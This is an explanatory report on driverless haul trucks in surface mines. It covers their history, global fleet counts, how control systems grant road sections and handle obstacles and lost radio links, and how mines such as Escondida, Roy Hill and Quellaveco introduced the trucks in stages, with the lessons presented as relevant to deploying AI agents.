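# Driverless haul trucks in mines and what they teach about deploying AI in stages

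## What is autonomous haulage, and how did it spread?

Autonomous haulage is the use of driverless trucks to carry ore and waste rock in surface mines. The trucks are part of an autonomous haulage system, which also includes maps, positioning equipment, a radio network and control-room software. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu delivered the first commercial fleet, of 11 trucks, to a Chilean copper mine in January 2008. The data firm GlobalData counted 5,684 driverless trucks worldwide in July 2026, about two thirds of them in China (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026).

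Mining companies mostly introduced these trucks through staged deployment, which means using a system within narrow limits at first and widening the limits as evidence of safety accumulates. Companies that release AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction) can do the same. Mining companies have done this for nearly two decades, so the question is which of their methods would also work for AI agents that start out in bounded settings, and where the comparison fails.

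### How a mine moves rock

An open-pit mine is a hole that miners deepen in steps. To reach the ore, they have to dig out the rock over and around it, called overburden or waste, and many mines have more waste than ore. An excavator, shovel or front-end loader fills a haul truck, a very large off-road truck that never leaves the site. The truck climbs out of the pit and tips ore at a crusher or stockpile and waste at a dump, as a Komatsu manager explained to Mining Magazine. Then it drives back empty and queues for the loader again. This cycle runs day and night.

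Driverless trucks follow the same cycle, and a person usually still does the digging. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* describes how the loader operator uses a touch screen in the cab to mark where the next truck should stand, then presses it again to send the truck off once it is full.

Komatsu's most common driverless truck, the 930E, carries 290 metric tons (Komatsu, 2026), and its larger 980E carries 400 (Komatsu, 2024). On most European roads, a lorry and its cargo can legally weigh up to about 40 metric tons together.

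The trucks also share the site with other vehicles. Water carts spray the roads to keep dust down. Graders level the surface, dozers clear spilled rock and shape the dumps, and light vehicles (mostly pickups) carry supervisors, surveyors and mechanics. Most of these still have drivers. In 2010 Peter Carter, then head of Komatsu's software subsidiary Modular Mining Systems, said the most challenging part of the work was writing software that could deal with this other machinery. *Autonomy Gradually Gains Momentum*, Walker's history of the field up to 2014, quotes the remark.

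### Why hauling came early

A haul truck drives the same few routes thousands of times, on private land where a single company has more control than anyone has over a public road. The company builds the roads, sets the speed limits and rights of way, and decides who may come in. It can rebuild a bend or junction that gives the trucks trouble, and it can require every other driver on the site to take a course and carry a transmitter.

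Mines have not automated digging as they have hauling, although both happen on the same private land. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US mine-safety research institute NIOSH, found no sign that driverless excavators were on the way. The industry had judged that their cost and risk outweighed the benefits, and the safety case for removing the operator was weak. Control of the site is therefore not enough to explain why driverless trucks came early, and mining companies also had strong reasons to remove the drivers.

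Cost was one reason for mines to adopt driverless trucks. Machine Design's *Drones come down to Earth* estimates that keeping one truck running around the clock takes four drivers, at salaries of up to $120,000 a year. Training, housing, meals, health care and flights to remote sites bring the total above a million dollars. Many of the mines are in places like the Pilbara, the iron-ore region in the north of Western Australia, where Walker describes high turnover among drivers and a shortage of people to replace them. The work is also dull, with shifts of 10 or 12 hours, and bored drivers make mistakes. Driverless trucks can also work without stopping for meal breaks or shift changes.

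It is harder to say how much this saves. John Meech, a mining professor at the University of British Columbia, estimated gains of 15% to 20% in production and a 10% to 15% cut in fuel use, but those numbers came from models of mine operations. Komatsu (2018) reported that its customers' unit costs for loading and hauling had fallen by more than 15%. Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026) reports a 20% rise in productivity at its first Australian site. Both firms sell the systems, so their figures are better read as what a good installation can achieve than as an average.

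The other reason was harm to drivers. Meech put the toll from human error at two or three truck operators a year worldwide. Drivers also sit for years in vibration, noise, dust and diesel fumes, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick trace the argument for automating on health grounds back to at least 1998. Whether driverless trucks have turned out safer is a separate question, and the evidence needs careful reading. *Autonomous Haulage*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, gives efficiency, cost, safety, and the difficulty of training and keeping operators as the reasons Caterpillar and the university set out to build a system together.

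But driverless trucks cost more than conventional ones, and a working mine has to redesign its operation around them. Walker noted in 2014 that only a few companies had tried them, and that most of the systems then running were in new pits, where planners could allow for driverless trucks from the start.

### From trials to the first fleets

Komatsu began looking into driverless trucks in the 1970s. *Vehicle Control of Unmanned Dump Trucks* (1992) describes how the early machines worked. A person drove the truck once along the desired path, memory chips stored the path as a series of points, and microprocessors then steered the truck along those points repeatedly. Engineers could copy the stored course to other trucks on a memory card. Managing a whole fleet was a separate problem, and at Komatsu's first major trial, in an Australian coal mine in 1995, the system could handle no more than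 four trucks.

Komatsu had almost no experience writing the software that a larger fleet would need. Modular Mining Systems had that experience, because it had been selling programs that dispatch manned trucks around mines since the 1980s. Komatsu bought a stake in Modular in 1996 and the rest in 2003.

Its American rival Caterpillar dates its own first tests to around 1989, at a proving ground in Arizona. In 1994 and 1995 it ran two prototypes at a limestone quarry in Texas, where they hauled more than 5,000 production loads over a 2.6-mile course, according to Equipment World's *Cat Deploys First Self-Driving 777 Dump Truck for Aggregates Industry (Video)*. The trucks could therefore do the basic job at a real site by the mid-1990s, but Caterpillar didn't launch a commercial system until 2013.

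Underground mines began using driverless trucks slightly earlier. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, De Beers had automated trucks at its Finch diamond mine in South Africa by 2006, and an access-control system kept people out of the production area where the trucks ran.

Komatsu approved full development of driverless trucks for surface mines in 2002. In December 2005 it began testing five trucks at Radomiro Tomic, a copper mine in northern Chile owned by the state company Codelco. In January 2008 it delivered 11 trucks to a new Codelco mine, Gabriela Mistral, usually called Gaby. Walker describes Gaby as the world's first surface mine to rely completely on driverless haulage. The 11 trucks moved 48.5 million tonnes in the 2008/09 financial year, or about 12,000 tonnes per truck per day, which is some forty full loads.

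Australia came second, though its rollout was slower than the usual date of 2008 suggests. Early that year the mining company Rio Tinto announced that it would bring Komatsu's trucks to the Pilbara. Occupational Health & Safety's *Automation Drives 'Mine of the Future'* (2008) reported that the system would start up before the end of the year and spread more widely by 2010. Trucks began running at the West Angelas iron-ore mine in December 2008, and Komatsu counts this as its second successful deployment. But E&MJ, a trade journal, described Rio Tinto as still "testing" the system. iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks* reported that the company ran five trucks there for several years, carrying only waste. Only in July 2012 did it put ten trucks into Yandicoogina, a production mine, where they hauled high-grade ore for the first time. West Angelas is better described as a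 long trial than as a commercial fleet like Gaby's in 2008, and it is the clearest early case of staged deployment in the industry.

Caterpillar's entry was gradual too. Starting in 2011, it ran three trucks for 21 months at Navajo, a New Mexico coal mine then owned by BHP Billiton (now BHP). The trucks moved overburden alongside a single manned loader while engineers revised the software. Commercial fleets followed at Fortescue's Solomon mine and BHP's Jimblebar mine, both in the Pilbara. A third maker, Hitachi, started with three trucks at the Meandu coal mine in Queensland and expected the trial to last three years.

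### How many trucks there are now

Autonomous haulage spread slowly in its first decade. In January 2018 Komatsu had just over 100 driverless trucks at work, in six mines on three continents. By then the company had tested a kit that converts an existing manned truck, and Rio Tinto had ordered 29 of the kits for its Brockman 4 mine. Such kits let a mine automate without replacing its fleet. At the Roy Hill iron-ore mine in Western Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, as The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reported in November.

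The trucks also spread to other materials. The Canadian company Suncor began a pilot in its oil sands in 2013, and gold mines followed. Caterpillar's *Newmont's Boddington Mine safely hauls more than 100 million tonnes of material* (2022) lists 36 driverless trucks and four staffed ones at the Australian gold mine. Komatsu's 1,000th very large driverless truck went to a gold operation in Nevada in April 2026.

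Most of the public totals come from GlobalData, which tracks fleets mine by mine. Mining Technology, a trade site, published GlobalData's counts for 2020 and 2021 and, in a later article, those for 2024 and 2025. S&P Global (2023) quoted the 2023 count. For 2022, Haight and Burgess-Limerick give 1,070 trucks, 706 of them in Australia, and credit another research firm, FutureBridge.

| Date | World | Australia | China |
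| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | 476 | 381 | not listed |
| May 2021 | 769 | 561 | not listed |
| 2022 | 1,070 | 706 | 69 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | 975 | not listed |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | not listed | 3,843 |

These numbers include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver. The Australian figure falls between 2023 and 2024, probably because the counting changed, since there is no report of mines putting drivers back in on that scale.

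Almost all the growth since 2024 has been in China, where the number of trucks rose nearly sevenfold in two years. In the rest of the world, it rose by about a fifth, from 1,518 to 1,841. That last figure is close to the combined total from the two manufacturers Komatsu and Caterpillar. Komatsu reports 1,000 very large trucks commissioned, and Caterpillar reports more than 820 in operation.

Forecasters underestimated the Chinese expansion. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cited a prediction of just over 1,800 trucks by the end of 2025, but the actual number was more than twice that. In 2025 Mining Technology forecast close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, and the count passed that within a year.

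In GlobalData's 2026 ranking, the three largest owners of driverless trucks are Chinese (Guanghui Energy, CHN Energy and Yankuang Energy), ahead of BHP and Rio Tinto. Two Chinese makers, Tonly and LGMG, are now ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. The Baishihu coal mine alone had 420 driverless trucks in 2025, more than BHP had in total. China Energy News (2026) reported in January that open-pit coal mines had 87.7% of China's driverless mining trucks. The trucks often come with support from a technology company, which works with the mine operator to keep the system running.

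GlobalData's total for China is probably too low, though. The same January article reported more than 4,000 driverless trucks running there by the end of 2025, which is more than GlobalData counted the following July. In August, China Energy News (2026) repeated the number, called it an incomplete count, and said the fleet had roughly doubled each year. Even if the Chinese fleet had not grown since December, the world total would be above 5,800.

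The suppliers' claims point the same way, but they count trucks shipped rather than trucks at work. *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives that company's total shipments as of August. EACON, another Chinese supplier, says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, according to Skillings (2026). A shipped truck may be waiting for commissioning, working abroad, or already retired, so adding these figures together would not give the number at work. The best available figure for 2026 is GlobalData's 5,684. It is best read as a minimum for the number of trucks that mines have equipped, with some doubt about how many of them run every day with no one in the cab.

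Even so, most haul trucks still have a driver. Mining Technology reported a GlobalData estimate that well over 10% of haul trucks in Australia, where the large fleets have been running longest, are autonomous or ready to be.

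## How does a driverless truck know where it may go?

A driverless haul truck follows a digital map of the mine's roads and may enter each stretch only after the control system has cleared it to. Sensors on the truck can make it slow down or stop, but they can't clear it to enter a new stretch. The other safeguards, from earth banks to training courses, are there because people and other vehicles have to work on the same roads.

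### One trip

After tipping its load, a truck needs to know its own position before it can return to the excavator. It estimates its position from navigation satellite signals and updates the estimate between readings using an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning. An error of a few metres could put the truck in the wrong lane, so ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless earth-moving machines, requires the system to detect when its position data are too inaccurate. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's summary of the standard, the truck must also carry enough spare sensors to stay safe if one way of finding its position fails.

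A truck needs a map as well as its position to know where it may go. Mine staff draw the haul roads, intersections and turning loops in the control system and release them for use, and the truck steers along these lanes. Permanent lanes don't work around an excavator because the digging point keeps moving, so Hitachi's software generates a new path to the loading spot the operator has marked. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the lanes could switch from one side of the excavator to the other.

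Fleet-management software then gives each truck a destination by assigning it to a loader or a dump. Separate software controls the truck's movements. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* describes two large wall screens in front of the operators, one showing data from the truck-control system and the other showing dispatching.

A truck that has been assigned a destination still needs permission to drive there. Hitachi's system grants permission using a method borrowed from the railways, which the company's engineers Hamada and Saito explain in *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*. The control system divides the route into sections and allows only one driverless truck at a time on each. As a truck nears the end of its section, it requests the next one by radio. If two trucks are approaching a point where their roads merge and truck A already has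 permission for that section, the system withholds permission from truck B until A has gone through.

A truck must request permission to continue early enough that it can still stop inside its own section if permission is refused or never arrives. In a Hitachi patent by Hamada, Sugawara and colleagues, the truck starts sending requests when the length of permitted road ahead drops below a threshold. The threshold depends on the truck's current speed and is always greater than the distance it needs to stop. The truck repeats the request until permission arrives.

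One reason for this approach is that mines have limited radio capacity. Tracking every truck's position in real time requires constant messages, whereas a truck with a permitted section needs to send one only occasionally. Hamada and Saito estimated that their method could handle about 1.7 times as many vehicles over the same radio network, assuming 2.5 manned vehicles for every truck.

The stretch that the system has cleared is the truck's permission line. Drivers of manned vehicles see it on the screen of their site awareness system, which also broadcasts their vehicle's position. A grader or a pickup has no fixed route, so Hitachi's software draws a buffer area in front of each manned vehicle instead of assigning it sections. If the buffer overlaps a truck's section, the control system orders the truck to slow down or stop, but it can only show the manned vehicle's driver a warning on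 the screen.

An onboard controller turns all this into steering and speed. Hitachi's conversion kit needs to control only the accelerator and the steering, because the truck's existing stability control handles slippery surfaces and sudden changes of speed. Once the excavator has filled the truck, the system sends it to a dump or a crusher. If the crusher is closed, an interlock should prevent the truck from tipping its load.

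### Obstacles and lost radio links

Permission lines keep trucks away only from machines whose positions the system receives. A truck also needs its own sensors to detect a fallen rock, a kangaroo or a pickup without a transmitter. Hitachi's trucks use radar and lidar. Lidar fires laser pulses and uses their reflections to measure distance. Radar does the same with radio waves, which get through dust better but give a coarser picture.

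Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes the company's lidar unit, which has 64 lasers that fire more than a million times a second. The points where the lasers hit something solid build up into a cloud. The unit spins at 600 revolutions per minute, or ten sweeps a second, so a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves about 1.1 m between sweeps. When something is in the way, the truck can slow down, stop or sound its horn.

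Detecting an object is easier than identifying it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a study of Jimblebar between 2014 and 2018, which found that trucks couldn't distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or from a vehicle without site awareness equipment. Braking for all of them is cautious, but a sudden stop is risky on a slippery road. Mine staff also told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that object detection doesn't work well when a truck is backing up, and that trucks had hit things behind them. ISO 17757 lists other causes of detection failure, including dirt on a sensor, vibration that knocks it out of alignment, and objects that are dark, transparent or very small.

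Driverless trucks respond differently to a failed radio link depending on the system's design. A Hitachi truck can continue to the end of the section it already has clearance for. At Jimblebar, trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network, and the hard braking often pushed them out of their lanes.

Hitachi's approach avoids the sudden stop, but it has a drawback that Hamada and Saito don't discuss. The order to slow down for a manned vehicle also travels by radio, so if someone drives into the path of a truck that is finishing its section without a link, only the truck's own sensors can make it brake.

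### How much room a truck needs to stop

Permission lines and sensors both depend on the truck having enough room to stop. During a delay of t seconds before the brakes take hold, a truck at speed v travels a distance vt. It then travels another v²/(2a) while slowing down at a rate a. The total is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A truck moving at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) travels 11 m during a one-second delay before braking. If it then decelerates at 3 m/s², it needs another 21 m to stop, for a total of about 32 m. At 1.5 m/s², which might happen on a road with poor grip, the total is about 52 m. These decelerations are illustrative and don't describe any particular truck.

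The eCFR's *Safety Devices and Maintenance Requirements* (part of the online edition of US federal regulations) gives the longest stopping distance that an inspector may accept for a mine vehicle. For vehicles over 400,000 pounds (181 metric tons), it is 148 feet (45 m) from 20 mph (32 km/h). A loaded Komatsu 930E is well over that weight, since its cargo alone exceeds it.

The rule is based on a deceleration of 9.66 feet per second squared (2.9 m/s²), close to the higher illustrative figure. But it includes a much longer delay, with 2.5 seconds for the brake system to respond and one second for the driver. At 20 mph, a vehicle covers about 31 of the 45 m before it starts to slow down. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to other speeds.

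| Speed | 1 s delay, 3 m/s² | 1 s delay, 1.5 m/s² | 3.5 s delay, 2.9 m/s² (US rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km/h | 11 m | 16 m | 25 m |
| 40 km/h | 32 m | 52 m | 60 m |
| 60 km/h | 63 m | 109 m | 106 m |

Removing the driver saves at most the one second of human reaction time. At 40 km/h, that would cut the stopping distance under the US rule's assumptions from 60 m to 49 m, before adding any time for the sensors and software to respond. Well-maintained brakes should do better than the legal limit, but inspectors test them on level, packed, dry ground at no more than 20 mph, and mines have long ramps. On a slope that drops one metre in ten, gravity reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s². The 32 m stopping distance then becomes about 42 m, and the 52 m distance becomes about 130 m.

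Even with perfect sensors, a truck travelling at 40 km/h would hit a vehicle that pulled out 20 m in front of it. Good detection therefore can't replace keeping other vehicles out of the truck's path.

### Operating modes and lights

A truck that has stopped isn't necessarily safe to approach. It depends on the truck's operating mode.

In autonomous mode, the truck does all its driving and hauling without an operator. In manual mode, a person in the cab drives it. The truck enters exception mode when a fault or a conflict with another vehicle makes it stop, and it may start again by itself once the cause clears. In suspended mode, it stays still until someone deliberately releases it, so people can walk up to it or climb aboard.

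WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines safety significant incident report no 286* describes how two driverless trucks moved in 2019 as workers were boarding them. The site awareness system projects a safety zone around each light vehicle, and a truck whose path crosses that zone goes into exception mode. If the people in the light vehicle park and switch off its equipment, the zone disappears and the truck can drive off, as both trucks did. Someone who doesn't know the modes could easily assume that switching everything off makes the area safer.

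Lights on the outside of the truck show which mode it is in, and ISO 17757 requires a visual indication of the mode. From the ground, those lights can be the only visible difference between a truck in exception mode and a suspended one, but they help only if people look at them and remember what they mean. The standard also requires that no single human error can change the mode by accident, and that people can switch a truck into autonomous mode from a safe position.

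In 2015, Western Australia's mines department published a code of practice for autonomous mining that uses the broader idea of a safe state. A machine, whether running or shut down, is in a safe state if a hazardous event is unlikely while autonomous activity continues. By that definition, a truck moving slowly along a clear road may be in a safe state, but one stopped in exception mode with someone on its ladder is not.

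### The operational design domain

A driverless truck works only under certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The engineering body SAE defines this as the "operating conditions" under which a particular automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

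Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this wording leaves terms such as "operating condition" undefined, and offers a mathematical version. Start with a list of attributes, such as road type, the presence of pedestrians, and speed. Each attribute has a set of possible values, D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination of those values:

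OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification then makes statements about the attributes. Shakeri's example is a car designed to drive on motorways, with no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The operational design domain is the part of the operational domain where every statement is true.

For a haul truck, a simplified specification might look like this:

- The truck is on a road that staff have mapped and released.
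- Its speed is within the limit for that road.
- Its position data are accurate enough to keep it in its lane.
- Every other vehicle nearby has site awareness equipment or an escort.
- Nobody is on foot in its path.
- The road has enough grip for the truck's speed.

A geofence, a software boundary that a machine may not cross, covers only part of the first statement because it restricts only the truck's location. After a heavy storm, a truck can be well inside its geofence, on a correctly mapped road, and still be outside its operational design domain because the surface is too slippery.

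People or software also have to check whether each condition holds, which Shakeri calls monitoring. Software can check the truck's speed and position continuously, but it is much worse at checking the road. According to the Jimblebar study, the trucks couldn't detect wet surfaces in advance and relied on traction control and on people adding lower speed limits to the map. So monitoring part of the operational design domain depends on people noticing changes and reporting them.

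The domain also depends on the particular system rather than just the place, because changing the sensors or software can widen or narrow it. When Caterpillar took its trucks to the Canadian oil sands, engineers had to develop a way for them to recognise ruts in soft, snowy roads and drive through them. A truck that treated a rut as an obstacle would stop and could get stuck. The new software let the trucks work on ground that the earlier version could not handle.

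### What the edge of an autonomous area consists of

A mine marks off an autonomous area where driverless machines may run. People still enter this area, and *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), guidance from the New South Wales Resources Regulator in Australia, mentions inspections, repairs, road maintenance, shift changes on manned machines, and service vehicles. The boundary therefore has to keep trucks in and most people out, and protect those who have a reason to enter.

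Mines use several layers of control. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends perimeter protection, signs, controlled entry points, and work areas marked out both physically and virtually. It also suggests that mines consider separate roads for light vehicles. The table groups the main layers by what makes them work.

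| Layer | Type | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth banks and gates | Physical | Upkeep, and people closing the gates |
| Separate roads for light vehicles | Physical | A mine layout with room for them |
| Signs and road markings | Physical, but works through a rule | Drivers noticing and obeying them |
| Map and geofence | Software | Accurate surveys and up-to-date drawings |
| Permission lines and buffer areas | Software | Position data and the radio network |
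| Site awareness system | Software for the truck, a rule for the driver | Working equipment, and drivers who read the screen correctly |
| Virtual lock on a work area | Software that a person switches on | Someone remembering to lock the area |
| Access permits | Rule | People applying for them and staff checking them |
| Escorts | Rule | The escort and the other vehicle staying together |
| Training | Rule | People remembering it and following it |

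An earth bank can physically hold back a vehicle with or without a driver, but a geofence restrains only driverless trucks and a stop sign restrains only people, so the map needs to match the markings on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision between a truck and a water cart at a turning loop that was in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground.

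Vehicles without site awareness equipment, such as a visiting contractor's pickup, may enter if they travel with an escort vehicle that has it. The control system keeps trucks clear of the escort, so staying close protects the visitor. This protection is weak. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention an escort vehicle that broke down and left the visitor with fewer safeguards, and a service vehicle that drove through an autonomous area with no escort.

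The virtual lock relies partly on workers following a rule. A worker in a light vehicle presses a button to close a work area to driverless trucks, and the software then reliably keeps them out. At Jimblebar, trucks drove into areas that workers had forgotten to lock or hadn't locked properly.

Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trust & Safety* that Australian safety law requires companies to reduce risk through engineering before they rely on human behaviour. Mines do this well at the outer edge of the trucks' area, where banks, gates and separate roads can keep most people away from the trucks. It is harder inside the area, because graders, water carts and dozers have to use the same roads as the trucks. A bank can't separate them, so their drivers depend on software and on following the rules.

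### Fixed rules, machine learning and newer systems

Most of the control system follows fixed rules. A section of road either has a truck on it or is free for the next one. If a truck leaves its lane, it brakes. Engineers can write these rules in advance and test whether the system follows them. Devitt and colleagues use "automation" for carrying out a predefined task in a highly certain environment, and "autonomous" for working with some independence under significant uncertainty. By those definitions, a haul truck following its permission line is mostly automation, even if the industry calls it autonomous.

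The truck uses machine learning to interpret what its sensors pick up. When Caterpillar first bought its lidar, trucks stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust. Jagath Samaraweera, a company consultant, says machine learning solved the problem and the trucks no longer even slow down for dust. That is a manufacturer's account of its own product. The company wanted a learned system because it is hard to write a rule that separates a dust cloud from a solid object in every kind of light and weather.

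This also creates a new way to fail. If the software mistakes dust for a solid object, the truck stops and the mine loses some production, but if it makes the opposite mistake, the truck may not brake. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite warnings by the engineer Missy Cummings that systems using machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new methods of safety engineering. The fixed rules limit the damage, because a mistake about dust doesn't give a truck permission to enter another truck's section. They give much less protection to a person in an unequipped vehicle, who doesn't appear on the map and depends on the truck's sensors to detect the vehicle correctly.

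Newer systems mostly extend central control to more kinds of vehicle. Gonzalez (2026), in *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, describes a move from driverless trucks to coordinated fleets. Komatsu and Toyota have been testing driverless light vehicles that take instructions from the same control and dispatch software as the haul trucks. Womp's *Mining’s Autonomous Ambitions* reported that the project was still at the pilot stage and that several vehicles were running at Komatsu's proving ground. If the project works, fewer people will have to drive among the trucks and interpret permission lines on a screen.

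Early mines mostly kept driverless and manned haul trucks apart, but in a mixed fleet they share the same roads. At one of the newer operations that Haight and Burgess-Limerick discuss, the control system treats manned trucks as if they were autonomous. This is easier with haul trucks than with graders or pickups, because manned haul trucks, like driverless ones, travel predictable routes. But the software can't brake a manned truck in the same way, so the driver has to follow instructions that a driverless truck would carry out automatically.

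## How do mines introduce the trucks, and how far have they widened the limits?

Mines usually start with a few driverless trucks in an area closed to other traffic, then add trucks or open more of the pit to them. Some have now automated hauling across an entire pit. Mines have been slower to move the trucks into other kinds of places, and the trucks still run on private land where one operator makes the rules.

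### The stages at one site

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum gave detailed advice on introducing driverless machines in its 2015 code of practice. For haul trucks, the advice comes down to seven steps:

1. Assess the risks and whether the site is suitable.
2. Redesign the roads and work areas.
3. Set up the first trucks in an isolated area.
4. Test their safety systems, their performance and how the parts work together.
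5. Formally accept the system, with a list of open defects.
6. Run a few trucks in production.
7. Expand to the rest of the fleet.

A project may end at the first step, because automation doesn't suit every site. The department sees the clearest benefits in bulk mining, where machines repeat the same work on a large scale, and warns that automation may be difficult in a geologically complex orebody. It advises companies to complete a thorough risk assessment before deciding to automate. A working mine must also identify the new hazards that will appear during the changeover and allow enough time for trials.

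Planners then check that gradients, road surfaces and turning circles meet the supplier's requirements. They also decide where to put fuel bays, workshops, crushers and meal rooms. If a meal room were in the middle of the trucks' area, for example, people would cross the haul roads several times a day.

Commissioning means getting the trucks running and checking that they work as intended. *Implementación y puesta en marcha de los primeros camiones autónomos* (Huamán Ortiz and Herrera Gutiérrez, 2022) describes commissioning at Quellaveco, a copper mine in southern Peru. Both writers work for Ferreyros, the Caterpillar dealer that prepared the trucks. After installing the equipment and software, technicians calibrated each truck's satellite receivers, inertial unit, brakes, steering and lidar.

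The department recommends commissioning trucks in a surveyed area away from the rest of the mine, partly because some of the tests are hazardous. For instance, someone has to cut a moving truck's radio link to find out whether it stops.

Safety tests cover functions like this one, and performance tests check whether the trucks haul as much as they should. Integration tests check whether the trucks, map, radio network and dispatching software work together, since each part can pass its own test and still fail when used with the others. Staff record every result with the software version they tested.

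A mine can accept a system that still has faults, but the department asks for a formal process for managing unresolved defects, so someone has to decide what to do about each one. If the trucks detect obstacles poorly when reversing, for example, the mine could keep other vehicles out of the areas where the trucks reverse.

When production begins, the department's advice is to "start simple and small and gradually build up capacity". According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, operators at a Queensland coal mine did this with semi-autonomous bulldozers, starting with two and gradually working up to four.

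The department expects a driverless operation to be at least as safe as one with drivers, even when communications fail. But its code sets no minimum number of hours or tonnes for a small fleet to complete before it can grow, so each mine has to work that out with its supplier.

### Three rollouts

BHP took five years to automate Escondida Norte, one of two main pits at Escondida in northern Chile, the world's largest copper mine. It began with a year-long pilot in a single zone. The trucks had moved 15 million tonnes when the pilot ended in the third quarter of 2021, according to the trade magazine International Mining. In 2022 Escondida had four driverless trucks, authorised to run until 2023, and BHP was studying plans for 52 by 2025.

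In July 2024, after two years in which the fleet had barely grown, International Mining reported only six trucks in full operation. A year later BHP announced that it had finished the programme with 33 trucks, more than five times as many, and eight drills. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues mention the announcement in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, a report on two accidents at the mine.

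By then BHP also had experience from Spence, another of its Chilean copper mines. Spence began its transition in 2022 and reached full autonomy in April 2024, with 33 trucks and five drills (BHP, 2024). Pedro Hidalgo, a BHP technology executive, called Spence a guide and expected much of what BHP learned there to carry over to Escondida, according to The Northern Miner's *BHP’s Spence copper mine in Chile now fully autonomous*. Some of it could not carry over, because each pit has its own roads and Spence uses a larger Komatsu model than the Escondida pilot did.

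Escondida Norte now moves more than 350,000 tonnes of material a day, according to BHP (2026), compared with an average of about 41,000 during the pilot. The pit accounts for 30% of Escondida's production, so most of the mine's output still comes from outside the autonomous area.

Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in the Pilbara, had trucks from Caterpillar and Hitachi and wanted a single system for both. It hired the Swedish equipment maker Epiroc to convert 77 trucks, as MQ World (2020) reported. The first phase was to test up to eight trucks and verify them in production. The full expansion was expected to start in mid-2021, according to iTnews' *Roy Hill to retrofit 77 haul trucks for autonomous operation*.

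The expansion slipped by almost two years. According to KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world’s largest single autonomous mine*, the number of trucks would start to grow in March 2023, the planned total had risen to 96, and the project would run until 2024. The published dates don't show whether testing, the supply of parts or something else caused the delay.

By October 2025 Epiroc had converted 78 trucks, and the planned total was back down to that number. But the mine had allocated only 60 of them to autonomous operation, according to Construction Equipment's *Roy Hill Mine Reaches Full Autonomous Conversion* (2025). It still had to start running the other 18 autonomously and finish work on the communications equipment in its other vehicles.

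Those other vehicles are a large part of any conversion. Decena (2022) reported for S&P Global that BHP planned to convert 41 haul trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment at South Flank, another Pilbara mine. BHP planned to do this one area at a time, through five autonomous zones.

Quellaveco was a new mine, so its owner, Anglo American, could plan for an entirely driverless fleet from the start. By September 2022 the fleet had 27 trucks, each able to carry 320 tonnes, and the mine had asked for one more. Ferreyros, the dealer, cut the average installation time by 58% and the calibration time by 60% as the work went on. Before Ferreyros handed the trucks over, they had to pass acceptance tests that Caterpillar and the mine had agreed on.

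| Mine | Starting point | First stage | Expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escondida Norte | Working pit | Year-long pilot in one zone, ending in 2021 | 4 trucks in 2022, 6 in July 2024, 33 in July 2025 |
| Roy Hill | Working mine with two makes of truck | Tests of up to 8 trucks | 78 converted by October 2025, with 60 allocated to autonomous operation |
| Quellaveco | New mine | First 4 trucks fitted out in a workshop | 27 trucks by September 2022 |

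A new mine like Quellaveco avoids the awkward period when only part of the fleet has drivers. But it has no earlier record of trucks with drivers on the same roads, which makes it harder to tell whether the driverless trucks are safer.

### What a small fleet can prove

Outsiders can't easily tell what evidence these companies needed before they expanded. Their published results mostly concern production, such as the 15 million tonnes at Escondida. Tonnage shows that the trucks worked, but not how many near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) there were, or how many would have stopped the expansion.

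Centinela, a Chilean mine with 11 driverless trucks and two driverless drills, collected its lessons more systematically. Henríquez Aravena's *Transferencia del conocimiento en autonomía para la implementación de equipos autónomos* describes how the team interviewed the people involved, searched operating data for deviations and brought in an outside consultant to examine the site. It then checked its findings in workshops. The team tracked the number of findings alongside the trucks' effective utilisation, which had a target of 85%, so production was still one of the main measures of progress.

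Even a pilot with no accidents can't rule out rare ones. Suppose that serious incidents happen independently, at an average rate of λ per truck per year. The chance that n trucks run for a year without one is:

P = e^(−λn)

With four trucks, this chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.75, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. A year without serious incidents is therefore barely consistent with that rate. At the same rate, a fleet of 33 trucks would have about 25 serious incidents a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the pilot alone can't establish that.

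A small fleet is much better at exposing common faults, such as a lane too tight for the trucks to follow, than rare ones. Gathering evidence about rare faults takes a larger fleet or a longer period. This is one reason Spence was useful to Escondida, since 33 trucks build up experience about eight times as fast as four.

### Rollouts that stalled

Some projects never reach the expansion stage. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found clear examples in underground mines, more than 50 of which have installed semi-autonomous loaders since 2006. An operator in a control room fills the bucket remotely, and the loader then drives itself to the dump and back.

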